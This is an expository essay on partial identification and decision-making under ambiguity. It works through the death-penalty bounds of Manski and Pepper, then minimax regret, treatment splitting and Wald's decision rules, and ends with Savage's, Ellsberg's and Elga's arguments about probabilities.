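Economists have disagreed for half a century about whether executions save lives. In 1975 Isaac Ehrlich estimated that each execution might save about eight lives. Thirty years later John Donohue and Justin Wolfers found that a seemingly trivial change to another team's model changed its estimate from eighteen lives saved per execution to eighteen lives lost.

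Manski and Pepper (2011) applied bounds to the question in *Deterrence and the Death Penalty*, a working version of their 2013 article. A 1972 Supreme Court ruling had effectively suspended the death penalty across the United States, and a 1976 ruling allowed it again. No state had a valid death penalty law in 1975. By 1977, 32 states with 70% of the population had one. The table gives homicides per 100,000 people.

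| Year | States with a death penalty law in 1977 | Other states | All states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 10.3 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| 1977 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 8.8 |

Manski and Pepper show that these figures yield three different estimates of what a death penalty law does to the homicide rate:

- **+2.8.** In 1977 the rate was 9.7 in states with the law and 6.9 in the others. The difference measures the effect of the law if the states that adopted it were in other respects like a random selection.
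- **−0.6.** In the states that adopted the law, the rate fell from 10.3 to 9.7. The fall measures the effect if nothing else would have changed the rate there. That is hard to believe, since the rate fell by 1.1 in the other states.
- **+0.5.** The rate fell by 0.6 in the states that adopted the law and by 1.1 elsewhere, so it ended up 0.5 higher than it would have been if both groups had followed the same trend. This is the national effect if they would have done so without the law, and if the law has the same effect in every state.

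The estimates differ because they rest on different assumptions about what would have happened under laws the states did not have. Sampling error does not contribute to the difference, because Manski and Pepper have figures for every state and treat the states as the whole population of interest.

To rely on fewer assumptions, Manski and Pepper assume only that the unobserved average rates lie between 0 and 35, since no state's rate in either year was above 32.8. If every state had had the law in 1977, the national rate would then have been between 0.7 × 9.7 = 6.8 and 6.8 + 0.3 × 35 = 17.3. If no state had had it, the rate would have been between 2.1 and 26.6. The effect of the law therefore lies between −19.8 and +15.2.

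The records for 1975 give a range of −9.6 to +25.4. If the effect was the same in both years, it must lie in both ranges, and so between −9.6 and +15.2. The new lower limit adds little, because the homicide rate in 1975 was 9.6 and the limit means only that the law could not have prevented more homicides than there were.

Assumptions about the trend help more. Let *β* be the change in the national homicide rate that would have occurred between 1975 and 1977 if no state had restored the death penalty. The rate in 1977 would then have been 9.6 + *β* without the law, and between 6.8 and 17.3 with the law in every state, so the effect lies between −2.8 − *β* and 7.7 − *β*. The law must have increased homicide if the rate would otherwise have fallen by 3 or more, and reduced it if the rate would otherwise have risen by 8 or more. Both assumptions are hard to defend, because the largest changes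 in any single state were a fall of 5.0 and a rise of 2.9. Under more moderate assumptions about the trend, the data do not show whether the law increased or reduced homicide.

| Assumptions, each added to those above it | Effect of the law on homicides per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Unobserved averages between 0 and 35 | −19.8 to +15.2 |
| Same effect in 1975 and 1977 | −9.6 to +15.2 |
| No national trend (*β* = 0) | −2.8 to +7.7 |
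| Unobserved averages between 2 and 15 | −2.2 to +1.7 |

Nine in ten of the observed state rates were between 2 and 15, which is the argument for the last assumption in the table. Someone who accepts all four assumptions can reject the estimate of +2.8 but not those of −0.6 and +0.5, and so still can't tell whether the law reduces or increases deaths.

If both groups of states would have followed the same trend without the law, the popular estimate of +0.5 is right for the states that adopted it, but the effect in the other states is still unknown. Manski and Pepper calculate that the national effect could then be anywhere from −1.9 to +8.3. Researchers who report +0.5 as "the" effect also assume, often without saying so, that the law would have had the same effect in the states that did not adopt it.

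A range alone can also leave out useful evidence. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) points out that two data sets may give the same range for a treatment's average effect even though only one contains clear evidence that the treatment helps a particular group. The paper recommends reporting the estimate for that group, known as a local average treatment effect, alongside the range.

### Is partial identification the same as underdetermination?

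Manski considers practical underdetermination "particularly close" to partial identification. The two often occur together, but each can occur without the other. A randomised trial with 20 patients may be too small to show which treatment is better. This is practical underdetermination without an identification problem, because the same trial with enough patients would show which is better. But when doctors have treated everybody, more records of the same kind would not help, because the doctors need data on untreated patients. Anyone deciding what research to pay for therefore needs to know whether more data of the same kind would help.

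Partial identification need not be permanent either. A trial that left some patients untreated could show how patients fare under surveillance. But even a perfect trial could not narrow some identified sets to a single theory. Suppose half the patients given treatment A survive, and so do half of those given B. One theory is that the choice of treatment makes no difference to any patient. Another is that half the patients would survive only with A and the other half only with B. No trial can distinguish these theories unless doctors can tell the two kinds of patient apart, because nobody can observe the same patient under both treatments. In 1951 the mathematician Maurice Fréchet worked out how far such separate results restrict the possible combinations. A planner who has to give everyone the same treatment, and cares only about the number of survivors, can treat the two theories as a single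 state. If a new test could identify who needs A and who needs B, the difference between the theories would matter, because under the second theory doctors could save every patient instead of half.

Another difference is that philosophers usually have in mind rivals that are whole theories, such as Newton's and Einstein's, while the members of an identified set are often just numbers, such as 0.53. Manski treats "theory" and "assumptions" as synonyms, but in that usage a researcher combines the theories with data to obtain the set, and the set's members are the possible answers.

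A planner choosing from a fixed list of actions may need only numbers. Numbers are much less useful when somebody proposes a new drug, because a range of scores under surveillance does not show what the drug would do, but a theory of why the disease stays dormant might.

In some identification problems, the competing explanations are whole theories. Manski discusses why pupils at the same school tend to get similar results. They may influence one another's work, respond to their schoolmates' social background, have the same teachers, or come from similar families. Suppose a school offers tutoring to half its pupils. If pupils influence one another's work, the other half should also improve, and their progress should further help the tutored pupils. If one of the other explanations fully accounts for the similarity, only the tutored pupils should benefit. Without strong assumptions, a school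 board can't tell from exam results which explanation is right, even with results from every school in the country.

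## How can a planner choose when credible theories favour different policies?

A planner can sometimes make an easy choice without settling a scientific dispute. For disease A in the earlier table, surveillance was better than treatment whether the disease mostly stayed dormant or mostly progressed. Decision theorists call this dominance. Action *d* weakly dominates action *c* if

*w*(*d*, *s*) ≥ *w*(*c*, *s*) in every state *s*, and *w*(*d*, *s*) > *w*(*c*, *s*) in at least one.

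Decision theorists generally agree that nobody should choose *c* in such a case, since switching to *d* cannot make things worse and may make them better.

Dominance can help even a planner who knows very little. Manski considers a planner deciding what share of a population to vaccinate. The planner knows how well the vaccine protects those who get it, but knows only two things about everyone else: how many fell ill at one past vaccination rate, and that more vaccination never makes unvaccinated people more likely to fall ill. Broadly, dominance then rules out low vaccination rates if the vaccine is cheap and high ones if it is expensive, but the planner still has to choose among the remaining rates.

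In many problems, dominance doesn't rule out any policy. Suppose that data and credible assumptions put the success rate of treatment A between 0.4 and 0.6 and that of treatment B between 0.2 and 0.9, and that every combination is possible. A is better by 0.4 if its rate is 0.6 and B's is 0.2, but B is better by 0.5 if its rate is 0.9 and A's is 0.4. Neither treatment dominates the other, so the planner needs another rule to choose between them.

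### Expected welfare, maximin and minimax regret

The oldest rule is to maximise expected welfare. The planner puts a probability distribution *π* on the states, averages the welfare of each action over them, and picks the action with the highest average:

max over *c* of ∫ *w*(*c*, *s*) d*π*(*s*).

Planners who don't think they can justify any particular probabilities have two well-known alternatives. Maximin picks the action whose worst outcome is best:

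max over *c* of [min over *s* of *w*(*c*, *s*)].

Minimax regret compares each action with the best one for the same state, and picks the action that can fall short by the least:

min over *c* of {max over *s* of [max over *d* of *w*(*d*, *s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*)]}.

The table applies all three to the example.

| Rule | Treatment A | Treatment B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected success rate, with equal weight on all values | 0.50 | 0.55 | B |
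| Lowest possible success rate (maximin) | 0.4 | 0.2 | A |
| Largest regret (minimax regret) | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | B |

If a planner maximises expected welfare, the choice depends on the probabilities. A planner who thinks B has a 60% chance of a 0.2 success rate and a 40% chance of a 0.9 success rate expects a rate of 0.48, and will prefer A if its expected rate is still 0.50.

Minimax regret has a simple form in problems like this one. Let A's success rate lie in [*a*₁, *a*₂] and B's in [*b*₁, *b*₂]. A planner who chooses A loses most if A's rate is as low as possible and B's is as high as possible, so A's largest regret is *b*₂ − *a*₁. Likewise, B's largest regret is *a*₂ − *b*₁. The planner should therefore choose B if

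*b*₂ − *a*₁ > *a*₂ − *b*₁, which is the same as *b*₁ + *b*₂ > *a*₁ + *a*₂,

and A if the inequality points the other way. (Manski's 2026 paper accidentally prints the same inequality for both treatments.) So the planner simply picks the treatment whose range has the higher midpoint, as someone who gave equal weight to all the values would. This equivalence depends on every combination of rates being possible and on the planner having only these two options.

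A planner who uses maximin ignores the top of both ranges. If B's range were [0.39, 0.99], the planner would still choose A, and might give up 59 successes per 100 patients to raise the guaranteed number by one. Minimax regret avoids this. Manski (2024), in *Credible Planning under Uncertainty*, argues that it also has a natural meaning, because an action with a small maximum regret is close to the best one in every state. The two criteria lead to the same choice if the best achievable outcome is equally good in every state, but in the example the best achievable rate ranges from 0.4 to 0.9.

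Minimax regret counts a missed benefit as heavily as a loss of the same size, which not every planner will want to do. Suppose A is the usual treatment and people would be outraged if success rates fell below 0.4. A planner could allow for this by counting each success lost below that level twice. B's worst case then scores 0 rather than 0.2, its largest regret rises to 0.6, and minimax regret picks A. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two rules may really be about how to measure welfare. Critics also object that adding an option the planner would never choose can change minimax regret's recommendation.

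In 1951 Leonid Hurwicz suggested an intermediate rule, which ranks actions by a weighted average of their worst and best outcomes. With weight *λ* on the best outcome, A scores 0.4 + 0.2*λ* and B scores 0.2 + 0.7*λ*, so the planner prefers B if *λ* is above 0.4. No calculation shows which value of *λ* is right. Manski accepts that planners have to choose a decision rule, just as they have to choose a welfare function and a list of credible theories.

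### Giving some patients each treatment

If the planner can give different patients different treatments, splitting them between A and B is better under minimax regret than giving everyone A or everyone B. In a 2009 article, Manski considered a planner who gives B to a randomly chosen fraction *δ* of patients and A to the rest.

If B is better by 0.5, the patients who received A lose out, and the average loss over all patients is 0.5(1 − *δ*). If A is better by 0.4, the average loss is 0.4*δ*. Raising *δ* reduces one loss and increases the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

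0.5(1 − *δ*) = 0.4*δ*, which gives *δ* = 5/9.

The largest regret is then 0.4 × 5/9, or about 0.22, compared with 0.4 if everyone gets B. The table shows the number of successes among 9,000 patients in the two extreme cases.

| Policy | A succeeds for 60%, B for 20% | A succeeds for 40%, B for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets A | 5,400 | 3,600 |
| Everyone gets B | 1,800 | 8,100 |
| 5,000 get B and 4,000 get A | 3,400 | 6,100 |

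The split falls 2,000 successes short of the best policy in both cases. Giving everyone A could fall 4,500 short, and giving everyone B could fall 3,600 short. For any two ranges in which neither treatment dominates, the fraction receiving B should be

*δ* = (*b*₂ − *a*₁) / [(*b*₂ − *a*₁) + (*a*₂ − *b*₁)].

Planners who use the other two rules would not split the patients. With equal weight on all values, moving a patient from A to B adds 0.05 to the expected number of successes, so an expected-welfare planner moves every patient to B. Each move also lowers the guaranteed number of successes by 0.2, so a maximin planner keeps every patient on A.

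Investors who maximise expected utility spread their money because an extra dollar matters less to them the richer they are. Similarly, an extra successful treatment may matter less to a planner the higher the overall success rate is. If welfare is the logarithm of that rate, a planner who maximises expected welfare might split the patients between A and B, and under Manski's formula for minimax regret, 5/11 of patients receive B instead of 5/9. The logarithm makes a low success rate more serious, which counts against B. Maximin still gives everyone A, because it depends only on how the planner ranks outcomes.

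These results assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else, which is false for vaccines and many laws. They also cover only two treatments. Jörg Stoye found in 2007 that the best allocation among three or more treatments is hard to characterise, and gave an example in which minimax regret assigns everyone to a single treatment.

### Is it fair to treat similar patients differently?

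Patients with the same disease and medical history would get different treatments under the split, and one group would probably do worse. Many people think a government or health service should treat like cases alike.

Manski distinguishes two senses of equal treatment. Before the allocation, patients are treated equally because each has the same chance of getting each treatment. Afterwards they receive different treatments, which Manski accepts is unequal. A planner who objects can subtract a fixed penalty from welfare whenever patients receive different treatments. In the example, splitting still has the smaller maximum regret if this penalty is below 0.4 − 0.22, or about 0.18. The planner would have to consider equal treatment worth about 18 successes per 100 patients before minimax regret favoured giving everyone B. Some people would insist on equal treatment however many successes it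 sacrificed, and decision theory does not show that they are wrong.

A planner could instead toss a weighted coin once and give everybody B with probability 5/9. This treats everyone alike, and the expected shortfall in each extreme case is still 2,000 successes. But the actual shortfall could be 4,500, so the coin doesn't protect the population the way a split does.

A planner may care how evenly outcomes are spread as well as how good they are on average. Zambrano (2025), in *Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment*, works out versions of all three decision rules for planners who dislike inequality.

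Perhaps the best argument for splitting is that it helps later patients. A random split is also an experiment, whereas giving everyone B would reveal nothing new about A. If outcomes appear within a year, the planner will know both success rates fairly precisely and can give the next year's patients whichever treatment is better.

Manski proposes adaptive minimax regret, in which the planner applies minimax regret again each year using what is known by then. This year's patients never receive a worse allocation for the sake of later ones. Unlike in an ordinary clinical trial, the planner draws patients from everyone with the disease rather than from volunteers, and follows them for as long as it takes to observe the outcomes that matter. The planner also uses minimax regret to decide how many patients receive the new treatment, while a trial usually gives it to a small share of the population.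 Another difference is that patients and doctors know who receives which treatment. This is a drawback for outcomes such as pain, which people may report differently when they know they have received a new drug.

### Deciding how to use a study

The planner in these examples chooses using fixed ranges, but a planner can often also wait for a study and use its results to decide. In 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald published a general theory of such decisions. A statistical decision function is a rule, fixed in advance, that assigns an action *c*(*ψ*) to every possible set of data *ψ*. A simple example is "Adopt the new drug if more than half the patients recover."

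The data depend partly on chance, so the same rule can lead to different actions in the same state. Wald judged a rule by the average welfare it would produce in a given state if researchers repeated the study many times. A planner can use this average in place of *w*(*c*, *s*) in any of the three formulas above.

With two actions, the regret of a rule turns out to be very simple. Suppose A has success rate *α*, B has a lower rate *β*, and the rule leads the planner to choose B with probability *p*. The average success rate is (1 − *p*)*α* + *pβ*, which falls short of the best possible rate by

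*α* − [(1 − *p*)*α* + *pβ*] = *p*(*α* − *β*).

Regret is therefore the probability of making the wrong choice multiplied by the welfare lost when that happens.

Suppose the usual drug is known to work for exactly half of patients, and 100 patients try a new one. Under the "success rule", doctors adopt the new drug if it works for at least 51 of them. A standard 5% test would require at least 59.

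| True success rate of the new drug | Rule | Chance of the wrong choice | Points lost if wrong | Regret in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | success rule | 6.5% | 8 | 0.5 |
| 58% | 5% test | 54% | 8 | 4.3 |
| 46% | success rule | 18% | 4 | 0.7 |
| 46% | 5% test | 0.6% | 4 | under 0.1 |

Doctors who use the test will almost never adopt a worse drug, but they will often miss a much better one. Over all possible success rates for the new drug, the largest regret is about 1 point for the success rule and about 4.3 points for the test. Stoye proved in 2009 that when a trial assigns equal numbers of patients to two treatments and each patient either recovers or doesn't, choosing the treatment with more recoveries minimises the largest regret.

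Manski and Tetenov applied this reasoning to an early trial of the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir for severe COVID-19. Within 28 days, 19 of the 99 patients who received the drugs had died, compared with 25 of the 100 who received only standard care. The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial's researchers reported observing no benefit. Manski and Tetenov found that, for a trial of this design, choosing the treatment with fewer deaths has a far smaller maximum regret than using a conventional test.

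A much larger British trial, RECOVERY, later found that the drugs did not reduce deaths. This doesn't refute the success rule, because doctors who adopt a drug that has no effect on deaths have no regret when welfare is measured by deaths alone. But they would have exposed patients to side effects without reducing deaths, so the welfare function needs to include both.

### Regret as a measure of inductive risk

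Manski suggests using regret to measure inductive risk because regret combines the probability of an error with the harm it does, and treats false positives and false negatives alike.

Using regret seems an improvement for a regulator who has to set a limit on dioxins. To compare the regret from a limit that is too strict with the regret from one that is too lax, the regulator must first decide how to weigh money against illness. This makes the value judgement explicit, whereas the usual 5% threshold hides it.

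But regret measures only the risk of acting wrongly. If two theories recommend the same policy, a planner who believes the wrong one has no regret. Some philosophers who write about inductive risk also worry about what scientists tell the public, and the harm from a false announcement may depend on how thousands of other people respond. To calculate regret in that case, someone would have to treat the announcement as an action and predict its effects.

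### Studies that are both small and incomplete

Most real studies have both sampling error and an identification problem. For example, a trial may be small, and its patients may differ from the people the planner has to treat. Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, give a complete minimax-regret solution for a simple version of this problem, drawing on earlier work by Stoye and others.

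Let *μ* be the average effect of a new policy on the people in the study. The planner's estimate of *μ* has a normally distributed error with standard deviation *σ*. The effect on the people who matter to the planner may differ from *μ* by up to *k* in either direction. So *σ* measures the sampling problem and *k* the identification problem. The solution depends on how they compare:

- If *k* is at most *σ*√(π/2), or about 1.25*σ*, the planner should adopt the policy for everyone if the estimate is positive and for nobody if it is negative. Surprisingly, this is exactly what someone who ignored the identification problem would do.
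- If *k* is larger than that, the planner should adopt the policy for everyone only if the estimate is above some number *k*\*, which is smaller than *k*, and for nobody if it is below −*k*\*. For estimates in between, one best rule is to give the policy to a fraction (estimate + *k*\*)/(2*k*\*) of the population.

Suppose *σ* is 2 points and *k* is 4. Then *k*\* is about 3.76. The planner gives the policy to 77% of people if the estimate is 2 and to everyone if it is 3.8, even though the policy's true effect could then be slightly negative (3.8 − 4 = −0.2).

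Why does a serious identification problem make a mixed policy better? If the planner simply follows the sign of the estimate, the policy's true effect could be as high as *μ* + *k*, and the planner will wrongly reject it with probability Φ(−*μ*/*σ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The regret is therefore

(*μ* + *k*) × Φ(−*μ*/*σ*).

When *k* is large, this is greatest for *μ* slightly below zero. The study then tends to favour the wrong policy, and the planner rejects one that might do a lot of good. Splitting the population limits the resulting loss.

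In the example, following the sign of the estimate has a largest regret of about 2.1 points, and the best rule reduces this only to 2.0. With a study a hundred times as large, *σ* falls to 0.2, but the largest regret from following the sign rises to about 3.5. This is because sampling error in the small study makes the planner's choice partly random when *μ* is near zero, which happens to hedge against mistakes, and the large study removes this protection. The best rule still has a largest regret of 2.0, or *k*/2, so the extra data do not improve the worst case. To improve it, the planner would need a study of people more like those who will receive the policy.

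Qiu and Stoye apply their solution to a hypothetical decision about educational subsidies in Colombia. Students qualified if their ability score and a measure of family wealth both passed a cutoff. Comparing students on either side of the cutoffs shows how much the subsidy helps those near the boundary. A planner considering raising the ability cutoff also needs to know how much the subsidy helps students some distance above the current one. Qiu and Stoye therefore assume a limit on how fast the benefit can change with ability, and try three limits for each of three possible increases in the cutoff. The minimax-regret planner leaves the cutoff alone in five of the nine cases and raises it with a probability between 6% and 24% in the other four. Qiu and Stoye admit that their choice of limits is ad hoc and that the application requires "leaps of faith".

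### When many rules tie

Ideally, a decision rule would give the planner one answer. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) shows that each of the standard ways of comparing rules has problems when the data do not determine the sign of a policy's effect and sampling errors are normal.

When even unlimited data might not reveal whether a policy helps or harms, dominance eliminates no decision rules. Even the rule of adopting the policy only when the estimate looks bad is not dominated by any other. For some values of what the data can reveal, the policy could be either helpful or harmful. At those values, a competing rule that adopted it more often would do worse if it were harmful, and one that adopted it less often would do worse if it were helpful. To dominate, the competing rule would have to adopt the policy equally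 often at all of those values, and with normal errors this is possible only if the two rules are the same. Dominance is much more useful if unlimited data would reveal the sign of the effect. In the simplest problems, it eliminates every rule except those that adopt the policy when the estimate is above a fixed threshold.

Maximin has the opposite defect, in that a maximin planner, under fairly general conditions, keeps the existing policy regardless of the data. This happens because the new policy is harmful in the worst case, and any chance of adopting it makes that case worse.

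Minimax regret uses the data, but if the identification problem is severe enough, infinitely many rules tie for best. In the example with *σ* = 2 and *k* = 4, another best rule gives the policy to a fraction Φ(estimate/2.49) of the population. That is 79% of people instead of 77% for an estimate of 2, and 94% instead of everyone for an estimate of 3.8. Any weighted average of the two rules also ties for best. Within a broad class of sensible rules, all the best ones randomise for some estimates.

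Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest choosing the rule that randomises least often, because officials may find it hard to give a policy to only part of the population. In the example, this is the rule with cut-offs at −3.76 and 3.76. It also has lower regret than the alternative for many values of *μ*, although both rules have the same maximum regret. This seems a sensible way to break the tie, but it relies on considerations that are not part of the minimax regret criterion.

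The same work considers a government that has no trial of its own but can see trials from several other countries, and assumes that effects differ more between countries that are less alike. If even the most similar country could have a very different effect, one optimal rule uses only that country's trial. If the possible difference is small compared with the sampling error, the government should combine that trial with those from other countries similar enough to be informative.

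### Other ways to handle the two uncertainties

*Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide, 2022) avoids some of these difficulties by treating the two kinds of uncertainty differently. The planner takes the worst case over what unlimited data could not settle, and averages over sampling error. For each action, the planner calculates the largest regret possible if the estimates were exactly right, repeats the calculation for many plausible values of the estimates, and averages the results. The planner then picks the action with the smallest average.

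This can lead to a different choice from treating the estimates as true. Suppose two studies each imply that a policy can do at most 3 points of good, but the true limit from each study is equally likely to be 1 or 5, independently of the other. The policy must satisfy both limits, so the smaller one applies. Suppose also that the policy could do up to 2.5 points of harm. A planner who treats the estimates as true compares 3 with 2.5 and adopts the policy. But the smaller of the two true limits is 1 with probability 3/4 and 5 with probability 1/4, so it is 2 on average. Because 2 is less than 2.5, the planner should reject the policy.

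Christensen and colleagues prove that treating estimates as true can be a poor strategy for this reason, at least by their own standard of averaging over sampling error. They test their method on 14 randomised trials of job training in various countries, asking whether to offer a programme to young men and young women in Germany in 2010. For some groups, their method gives a different recommendation from treating the estimates as true. It is much easier to use in realistic problems than full minimax regret, but it does not protect the planner against the worst case for sampling error.

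Another approach is to minimise the average of squared regret, which treats one large mistake as worse than several small ones with the same total. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) shows that a planner who does this should split the population even if the identification problem is small. Whether a planner should split the population therefore depends on their attitude to large mistakes as well as on the quality of the evidence.

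Many of these theorems assume that sampling errors are exactly normal. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, explain why this is hard to justify as a large-sample approximation. In the usual approximation, sampling error vanishes while the identification problem stays the same size, so very many rules have the same maximum regret. They instead let the sampling error and the identification problem shrink together, and focus on the hardest case, in which the data favour neither option. The limit is a problem with normal errors, like the one Qiu and Stoye solve, and a rule that is best for this limit problem is approximately best for the original data.

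They recommend this method when sampling error and the identification problem are about equally important. When there is so much data that only the identification problem matters, they suggest putting the estimates into the formula for known ranges. In the simple problem with an effect between *μ* − *k* and *μ* + *k*, a planner using that formula gives the new policy to a fraction (*μ* + *k*)/(2*k*) of the population. This is the same as Manski's formula for splitting patients between two treatments.

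Exact solutions exist for only a few kinds of problem, and finding a minimax rule can be computationally intractable. In 2025 two research teams independently published algorithms that search for a minimax rule by treating the decision as a game against an opponent who picks the worst state for the planner. Qiu and Stoye report that one algorithm closely reproduces the known solution to their simple problem, but that nobody yet knows how well either will work on harder problems.

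## Should the planner put probabilities on the theories?

Maximin and minimax regret need only a list of theories and a score for each action under each theory. Bayesians think the planner should also say how likely each theory is, because otherwise relevant evidence can go unused. In the original medical example, surveillance scores 90 if the disease mostly stays dormant and 50 if it mostly progresses, while aggressive treatment scores 65 either way. A planner who must give everyone the same care and uses minimax regret picks surveillance, because its largest regret is 15 points, compared with 25 for treatment. Suppose evidence from related diseases then persuades the planner that the dormancy theory has only a 5% chance of being true. Surveillance now has an expected score of 52, compared with 65 for treatment. Minimax regret still picks surveillance, because the dormancy theory remains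 possible and the scores under each theory haven't changed.

A list of theories without probabilities can't show that one of them is unlikely. The planner could drop dormancy from the list, but would then be ignoring a theory with a 1 in 20 chance of being right.

A planner who doesn't use probabilities still isn't neutral between the theories. Under maximin, the planner chooses treatment, just as someone certain of progression would. In 2001 the economist Christopher Sims made a similar complaint about worst-case methods in macroeconomic policy. He thought policy makers could use these methods to find beliefs worth considering, but should then check whether the beliefs that would justify the recommended policy were plausible.

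Minimax regret performs strangely on this check. Under this rule, a planner who can divide the patients puts 25/40 of them, or 62.5%, under surveillance. A planner who maximised expected welfare would be willing to divide them only if the chance of dormancy were exactly 37.5%, the break-even chance calculated earlier. For disease C the break-even chance is 90%. These figures depend only on the scores, so evidence about how likely dormancy is does not change them.

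### Savage's axioms

The most influential argument for probabilities comes from the American statistician Leonard Savage, who had himself proposed minimax regret in 1951. In a 1954 book, Savage set out axioms for consistent choice. The first requires a person to rank all possible actions. Under another, the sure-thing principle, a person comparing actions should ignore any state in which they have the same outcome. Suppose two flu vaccines work equally well against one strain but differently against another. A planner's preference between them should not depend on how well they work against the first strain.

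Savage proved that anyone who obeys all his axioms chooses as if they had put a single probability distribution on the states and maximised expected utility. Planners who use maximin or minimax regret sometimes break an axiom.

The theorem does not determine which probabilities to use, so someone certain that vaccines cause flu can obey every axiom. It also gives no reason to accept the axioms. *Credible Planning under Uncertainty* quotes Savage's admission that he could not say much about why, or when, people should want to be more consistent than logic requires.

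### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that break Savage's axioms but seem sensible to many people. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein 2008), a draft of their 2009 article, uses a version with an urn of 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and the table shows what four bets pay.

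| Bet | Black | Red | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. The bets they prefer have known chances of winning, 40 in 120 and 80 in 120. But no probability distribution fits both choices, because the first implies that black is more likely than red and the second implies the opposite. The choices also break the sure-thing principle. Within each pair, the bets pay the same if the ball is yellow, and without the yellow column the two choices are identical.

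Ellsberg reported that thoughtful people stuck to these choices after reflection. He would not call them irrational, adding "I am included among them." Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) describe the extensive experimental research that followed.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people in the experiment are misapplying a habit that makes sense in everyday life, where someone who offers you a bet on an urn with unknown contents may have filled it so that you will lose. In the experiment nobody can change the contents to make you lose, so the caution is a mistake. If they are right, the same caution would be a mistake for a planner facing a disease, because there is no opponent there either.

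Ellsberg's example also supports minimax regret less than one might expect. The number of red balls could be anything from 0 to 80, and 40 is in the middle, so bets 1 and 2 have the same largest regret, and so do bets 3 and 4. Minimax regret therefore gives a planner no reason to share the usual preferences.

### When information arrives between choices

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that does produce Ellsberg's choices. Under maxmin expected utility, a person starts with a set of probability distributions, scores each action by the lowest expected utility that any of them implies, and picks the action with the highest score. If the probability of red can be anything from 0 to 2/3, bet 1 scores 3.3 and bet 2 scores 0, while bet 3 scores 3.3 and bet 4 scores 6.7.

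Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that people who choose in this way may avoid free information. Suppose someone must choose between bets 3 and 4, and can first find out whether the ball is yellow.

1. Before finding out, the person prefers bet 4, which scores 6.7 against 3.3 for bet 3.
2. If the ball turns out not to be yellow, it is black or red. The probability of black is now at least 1/3, which is its value if all the other 80 balls are red. The probability of red could be zero.
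3. Betting on black therefore scores 3.3 and betting on red scores 0, so the person switches to bet 3.
4. If the ball is yellow, both bets pay 10 anyway. The person who looks will therefore always end up with the payoffs of bet 3.
5. By the person's own original reckoning, looking reduces the score from 6.7 to 3.3. Someone who foresees this would pay up to 3.3 not to be told.

People who don't foresee the switch may pay a small fee to find out about yellow and end up with bet 3 minus the fee, when they could have had bet 3 without paying.

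People could also stick to their original plan, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to letting sunk costs affect a decision. Suppose someone who starts with bets 1 and 2 can pay 3 to add a prize of 10 for yellow. Under maxmin expected utility, the prize is worth buying. After learning that the ball is not yellow, those who bought the prize and stick to their plan bet on red, and those who did not buy it bet on black. Yet yellow is now impossible, and the buyers have already spent the 3 whichever colour they choose.

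Al-Najjar and Weinstein leave minimax regret aside, but it can lead to the same kind of switch. If a winning bet on red pays 11 instead of 10, someone using minimax regret chooses bet 4 at the start, but bets on black after learning that the ball isn't yellow. Someone with a single probability distribution who updates it by Bayes' rule never has this problem, because the plan that was best at the start is still best after the update.

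A planner without probabilities can avoid paying to stay ignorant by choosing, before seeing the data, a complete rule for using them, as Wald proposed. Extra data can't worsen the best rule's guarantee, because the rule could ignore them. But officials would have to follow the rule even if they would choose differently after recalculating, and a new government might refuse.

### Elga's two bets

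The philosopher Adam Elga has a simpler argument against sets of probabilities. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines someone whose evidence about tomorrow's weather is so vague that their probability of rain is the whole range from 10% to 80%. The person cares only about money and will receive two offers, one straight after the other:

- The dry bet wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains.
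- The rain bet wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry.

The person knows about both offers in advance and will learn nothing about the weather between them. Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both is irrational.

Someone with a single probability of rain will never want to refuse both bets. The dry bet is worth taking if rain is less than 60% likely, and the rain bet is worth taking if rain is more than 40% likely, so at least one is always worth taking. But the range from 10% to 80% includes probabilities above and below each threshold. Many rules for sets of probabilities then allow the person to refuse the dry bet and afterwards refuse the rain bet. If the person considers each bet separately, maxmin expected utility requires refusing both, because the lowest expected payoff is −$5 for the dry bet and −$7.50 for the rain bet.

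Two other rules might prevent this. The first is to act on the midpoint of the range, 45%, which would lead the person to accept both bets. Elga objects that this rule puts a price of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. If the evidence is too vague to support an exact probability, it is odd for it to support an exact price. The second rule is that refusing the dry bet commits the person to accepting the rain bet. But once the person has refused the dry bet, the rain bet has the same consequences for them as for someone who never heard of the dry bet. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people have exact probabilities.

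Isaac Levi, a philosopher who defended sets of probabilities, accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets. He saw no obligation to use the same probability in two separate decisions. Bradley and Steele argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that people with imprecise probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. Sahlin and Weirich defend maxmin expected utility in particular in *Unsharp sharpness*.

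A planner can often avoid the problem by considering related decisions together. The two bets together guarantee a gain, so a planner who follows maxmin expected utility would accept them as a package. But if two government departments each applied the rule to their own budget, each could refuse one bet, and the public would miss out on the guaranteed gain.

Minimax regret passes Elga's test. By refusing either bet, the planner could miss out on $15, while by accepting it the planner could lose only $10, so the planner accepts both. With only two options, minimax regret amounts to the midpoint rule, so it also sets exact prices. Those prices follow from a rule that the planner adopted because the evidence did not settle what to do, so the planner doesn't have to claim that the evidence justifies them.

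### An option that changes the choice without being chosen

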